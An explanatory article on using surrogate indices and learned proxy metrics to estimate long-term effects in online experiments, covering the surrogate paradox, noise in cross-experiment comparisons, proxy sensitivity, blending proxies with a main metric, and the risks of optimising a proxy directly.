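Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine two such datasets in three steps:

1. In the older records, fit a model that predicts the outcome from the surrogates and from each reader's background. Its prediction is the surrogate index.
2. Calculate the index for every reader in the experiment.
3. Subtract the control group's average index from the treatment group's.

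If the model is linear, this means multiplying the effect on each surrogate by its coefficient and adding the results. For example, suppose that last year each extra minute of daily reading was associated with a renewal rate 2 percentage points higher, and each saved article with a rate 5 points higher. If the new design increases daily reading by 3 minutes and reduces saved articles by 0.2, its estimated effect on the renewal rate is 3 × 2 − 0.2 × 5 = 5 percentage points.

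The method needs a randomised experiment (or one that adjusts for how people came to get the treatment) and two assumptions. Surrogacy means that, among readers with the same surrogates and background, knowing who saw the new design would not help predict renewal. The design must therefore affect renewals only through the surrogates. Comparability means that readers with the same surrogates and background have the same chance of renewing in both datasets. The site cannot test either assumption with these data, because no reader's record shows both which design they saw and whether they renewed.

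An index that predicts sales from clicks overestimates a clickbait advertisement's sales if the older records come from informative advertisements. People who click on informative advertisements are often interested in the product and buy it, while clickbait attracts clicks from people with no such interest. Athey and colleagues suggest adding more surrogates, such as time spent on the seller's website, which would probably reduce the bias.

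Athey and colleagues tested the index on GAIN, a Californian programme of the 1980s that helped welfare recipients find work. A randomised trial in Riverside had 4,405 people in the programme and 1,040 in a control group. Over nine years, the programme raised the average quarterly employment rate by 6.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.2. They set Riverside's later outcomes aside and tried to predict this effect using records of 13,725 people from three other places.

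| Quarters of early data | Average effect so far, in points | Surrogate index estimate, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

The programme's effect faded, so extrapolating from the first six quarters would have given an estimate nearly twice the actual effect. The index came close to the actual effect using those same six quarters, seven and a half years before the full results were available. Its standard error was only 0.6 points, because it leaves out variation in employment that the surrogates don't explain.

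Athey and colleagues could check the assumptions because they had the data that would normally be missing. After accounting for six quarters of surrogates, they found that the programme had almost no remaining effect on employment (0.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.8), as surrogacy requires. Comparability failed, since the employment rate was 1.1 percentage points lower in Riverside than elsewhere among people with the same surrogates and background. Such a difference adds little bias to the estimated effect if it is about the same at every level of the surrogates, because it cancels when the treated and control groups are compared.

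Without these checks, if surrogacy might fail in any way, the effect could be anywhere from −18.6 to +12.4 points. The test was also fairly easy, because the surrogates included the first sixth of the outcome itself and the older records came from other sites of the same programme.

### How a surrogate can rise while the outcome falls

The news site's index would be misleading if long reading sessions were a sign of keen readers but didn't cause renewal. Suppose half the readers are keen and half are casual, but the site can't tell them apart.

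| Readers | Long sessions, old design | Long sessions, new design | Renewals, old design | Renewals, new design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keen | 80% | 90% | 90% | 85% |
| Casual | 20% | 40% | 30% | 25% |
| All | 50% | 65% | 60% | 55% |

Under the old design, 78% of readers with long sessions renew, compared with 42% of the others. The index therefore predicts that renewals will rise from 60% to 0.65 × 78% + 0.35 × 42% = 65.4%. They actually fall to 55%, even though long sessions and renewals are positively correlated under both designs.

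The predicted gain comes entirely from confounding, because session length has no effect on renewal within either group. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that hidden differences between users make surrogate estimates too high in this way. If the site had recorded which users were keen before the experiment, the index would have predicted no change. It would still have missed the 5-point loss, because the new design puts readers off in a way that session length does not reflect.

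This reversal is called the surrogate paradox. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* gives the example of a drug that was approved because it reduced ventricular arrhythmias (irregular heartbeats associated with cardiac death). Later trials linked the drug to a significantly higher risk of cardiac death.

*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists three conditions that together rule out the paradox. Higher surrogate values must go with better outcomes, the treatment must shift the surrogate upwards across its whole range, and treated people must do no worse than untreated people with the same surrogate value. The news example meets the first two but not the third, because the renewal rate among readers with long sessions falls from 78% to 67%. The site can't check the third condition because it has no renewal data for the new design.

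Reversals seem to be rare in ordinary product testing. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts, including staff from 15 online platforms. Most did not consider reversals a common problem, and they thought published work overstates them because reversals make interesting stories. The main exceptions were changes to content quality or relevance, aggressive monetisation in games, and some pricing experiments. For example, when Bing deliberately made its search results less relevant, users first put more effort into refining their queries and later came back less often. The first exception matters most for a site that trusts its editors over dwell time, because it is trying to improve content quality.

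The index also has a mixed record as a basis for decisions. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (2023) applied it to 200 A/B tests at Netflix and compared launch decisions based on the index with those based on two months of data. The two-month data supported 79% of the launches chosen using the index, and the index identified 65% of the launches that the two-month data supported. Its estimates were almost unbiased on average. Some of the disagreement may come from noise in the two-month results, and even two months may be too short to reveal a slow reversal.

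### Comparing experiments instead of users

A site that has run many long experiments can estimate how each change affected both the surrogate and the true outcome, then check whether changes that raised one also raised the other. Keen readers no longer bias the comparison, because randomisation puts similar shares of them in both groups.

The two kinds of comparison can disagree. According to *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, a surrogate can predict which patients survive even though treatments that improve it don't extend survival, for instance because the risk of lethal side effects rises with the benefit. *When Offline Evaluation Misleads* reports a similar conflict at an online marketplace that used a same-day signal to choose among five push notifications. Users who gave the signal were more likely to convert, for example by making a purchase, within 30 days. But the notifications that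 did best on the signal tended to do worst on conversions, with a rank correlation of about −0.8. This is weak evidence because there were only five notifications, though the correlation became positive when the signal was measured over a longer period.

Comparing experiments introduces another problem, because a site has only noisy estimates of each effect. If the treatment group happens to contain slightly more keen readers, both reading time and renewals will look better even if the design did nothing. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, illustrate this with simulated data. The true effects on the proxy and the outcome have a correlation of only 0.2, but the noise has twice their variance and a correlation of 0.7. The estimated effects then have a correlation of

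(0.2 + 2 × 0.7) / (1 + 2) = 0.53

*Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments* (Bibaut, Chou and colleagues, 2024) shows that running more experiments of the same size does not remove this bias. The site would only get a more precise estimate of 0.53. Larger experiments would help because they contain less noise. A remedy that needs no extra users is to split each experiment's users into two random halves, then measure the effect on the proxy in one half and the effect on the outcome in the other, so that a chance surplus of keen readers in one half does not affect the measurement in the other. Bibaut and colleagues use a more efficient version, which compares each user's result with the effect estimated from all the other users in the experiment.

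Even a perfect estimate of this relationship captures only the effects of past changes. If a new design harms readers in a way no earlier design did, the old experiments will not show it.

### Sensitivity and agreement

A proxy can track the true outcome closely and still be useless if the effects on it are too small to measure. Tripuraneni and colleagues therefore define a proxy's quality as the correlation between its measured effect and the true effect on the outcome:

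quality = (correlation between true effects) / √(1 + noise variance / variance of the proxy's true effects)

The best proxy therefore depends on the size of the experiment. Suppose metric A has a correlation of 0.8 with the outcome and a noise ratio of 15, while metric B has a correlation of 0.4 and a noise ratio of 1.25. Their qualities are 0.20 and 0.27, so B is better. With 20 times as many users, the noise ratios fall to 0.75 and 0.06, and the qualities rise to 0.60 and 0.39, so A is better.

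Tripuraneni and colleagues combine several metrics into a weighted average that maximises quality for an experiment of a given size. They tested the method on 307 A/B tests of a large recommendation system, evaluating each proxy on held-out experiments. The combination had a quality of 0.30, compared with 0.26 for the best of its three component metrics. If effects are normally distributed around zero, a quality of 0.30 means that the measured proxy effect has the same sign as the true effect in only about 60% of experiments. Many of the errors would involve effects close to zero, where a wrong decision does little harm.

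In *Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics*, Zito, Greaves and colleagues (2025) examine the same trade-off across 70 metrics and more than 300 experiments. The metrics that most often showed a significant effect tended to agree least with the long-term number of daily active users. The short-term number of active users agreed best but was the least sensitive. Their method finds the combinations of metrics for which no other combination is better in both sensitivity and agreement with the long-term result. The designer then chooses among them.

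They then followed the chosen proxy through more than 500 later experiments. It showed a significant effect 8.5 times as often as the short-term count did. When the long-term effect was significant, the proxy detected it 72% of the time, compared with about 40% for the short-term count, and was never significant in the opposite direction. In other analyses, such reversals occurred in fewer than 1% of experiments.

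This is good evidence that a learned proxy can keep working on new experiments of the same kind. But "long-term" here meant the last week of a 30-day experiment, and some of the reversals at Facebook and YouTube took longer to appear. Both methods also assume that future changes will resemble past ones, and Zito and colleagues' company refits its proxy every five or six months in case they don't.

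### Weighting the proxy against the true outcome

Sometimes an experiment does measure the true outcome, but too imprecisely to settle the decision. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, proposes a weighted average of the two estimated effects ("north star" is a common name for a company's main metric). The company launches a change if this average is significantly above zero. The weights that bring the largest expected gain in the true outcome are approximately proportional to

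(Σ + (1 + z²) × 2Ω/n)⁻¹ Γ

Σ describes how the true effects on the two metrics vary together across experiments, and Ω describes how the two metrics vary together across individual users. Γ contains the covariance of each metric's true effects with the true effects on the outcome, n is the number of users in each group, and z is the significance threshold.

In Chou's simulation, the proxy's true effects have a variance of 1 and the outcome's a variance of 0.01, with a covariance of 0.08. Users' measurements have variances of 25 and 16 and a covariance of 8, and z is 1.645. With 10,000 users per group, (1 + z²) × 2/n is 0.00074. Adding 0.00074 × Ω to Σ gives variances of 1.0185 and 0.0219 and a covariance of 0.0859. The two weights are then in the ratio

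(0.0219 × 0.08 − 0.0859 × 0.01) : (1.0185 × 0.01 − 0.0859 × 0.08) = 0.00089 : 0.00331

so the proxy gets 21% of the weight and the true outcome 79%. These percentages understate the proxy's influence, because its effects are typically ten times as large. The last column of the table corrects for this by measuring each effect in standard deviations.

| Users per group | Weight on the proxy | Weight on the proxy, in standardised units |
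|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 93% | 99% |
| 10,000 | 21% | 73% |
| 100,000 | 2% | 20% |

A company that judged changes only by the proxy would launch 28% of those with no effect on the true outcome if its experiments had 1,000 users per group, and 45% if they had 20,000. The rate rises because these changes do affect the proxy, and larger experiments detect more of those effects. Judging by the true outcome alone would keep the rate at 5%.

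Chou applied the method to 15 A/B tests at Netflix, with clicks as the proxy and plays as the outcome. At the typical size of 5 million users per group, the best blend put 52% of the weight on clicks. Below about 2 million users, the best blend was clicks alone, and at 25 million it put about 90% of the weight on plays. By the same logic, a team with a few hundred expert grades per experiment would have to rely mostly on its proxy, even though it trusts the experts more.

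### When a system optimises the learned proxy

Past experiments mostly tested small changes, but a system that optimises a proxy may make large ones. Bibaut and colleagues prove that small experiments show roughly how fast the outcome changes with the proxy near the current product. This approximation gets worse as effects grow or as the relationship between proxy and outcome becomes more curved.

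In the newsroom example, ten hours are divided between headlines and fact-checking, and clicks depend only on the headlines. Suppose the newsroom now spends one hour on headlines, and each past experiment moved a few minutes to or from headlines. Across those experiments, effects on clicks and effects on true value would be almost perfectly correlated, with each extra unit of clicks accompanied by about 0.67 units of value. If a system then maximised clicks by spending all ten hours on headlines, clicks would rise by 2.2 units. The learned relationship would predict a gain in value of 1.4, but value would fall by 0.8.

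There is some direct evidence that learned proxies can remain useful when optimised. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) trained a targeting policy on a surrogate index for 18-month revenue and later compared it with one trained on actual 18-month revenue. Sigerson and colleagues describe the two policies' results as similar. A policy trained on revenue from the first one to six months did not detectably improve on existing practice. However, a targeting policy only decides who gets a treatment, so it has much less room to exploit errors in the index than a system that generates its own content.

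In a less restricted case, Zito and colleagues found several metrics that tracked long-term use but were too narrow for their proxy. They added these metrics directly to the machine-learning systems, which led to several launches that improved users' long-term experience. They don't say how many attempts failed, or whether the metrics still tracked long-term use afterwards.

A designer can check a proxy before optimising it, but passing the check is only weak evidence that the proxy is safe to optimise. *When Offline Evaluation Misleads* recommends checking that actions with higher average proxy scores also have better average outcomes. One of its tests used public data on seven types of forest, with a classifier's confidence as the proxy and correct answers as the true outcome. The researchers gave rare types increasing weight in training, a common way to handle unbalanced data. At a moderate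 setting, the policy that maximised confidence was 27% less accurate than always giving the most common answer. Yet the correlation between actions' average proxy scores and average outcomes was still positive, at 0.21, and turned negative only at stronger settings. The study therefore treats a pass as enough to justify a live test.

If true outcomes keep arriving, but late, a system can also keep correcting its proxy. *Learning from Delayed Outcomes via Proxies with Applications to Recommender Systems* (Mann, Gowal and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of predicting whether a customer will finish an e-book within 90 days. One model predicts how far customers will have read after a day, and a second predicts from this whether they will finish. The second model learns from all books at once, so the system doesn't have to wait 90 days to make useful predictions about a new one. This works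 poorly if the same amount of early reading predicts different outcomes for different books, so Mann and colleagues add a correction that depends on the book. In tests on software projects and marketplace purchases, the corrected version predicted better than both the uncorrected version and a model that ignored the proxy.

Many small launches can also add up to a large change. Zito and colleagues recommend keeping a long-term holdback, a group of users who receive none of the changes that the company launched based on the proxy. If these users end up more active than everyone else, the company will know that the launches reduced activity overall despite improving the proxy, but not which launches were responsible.
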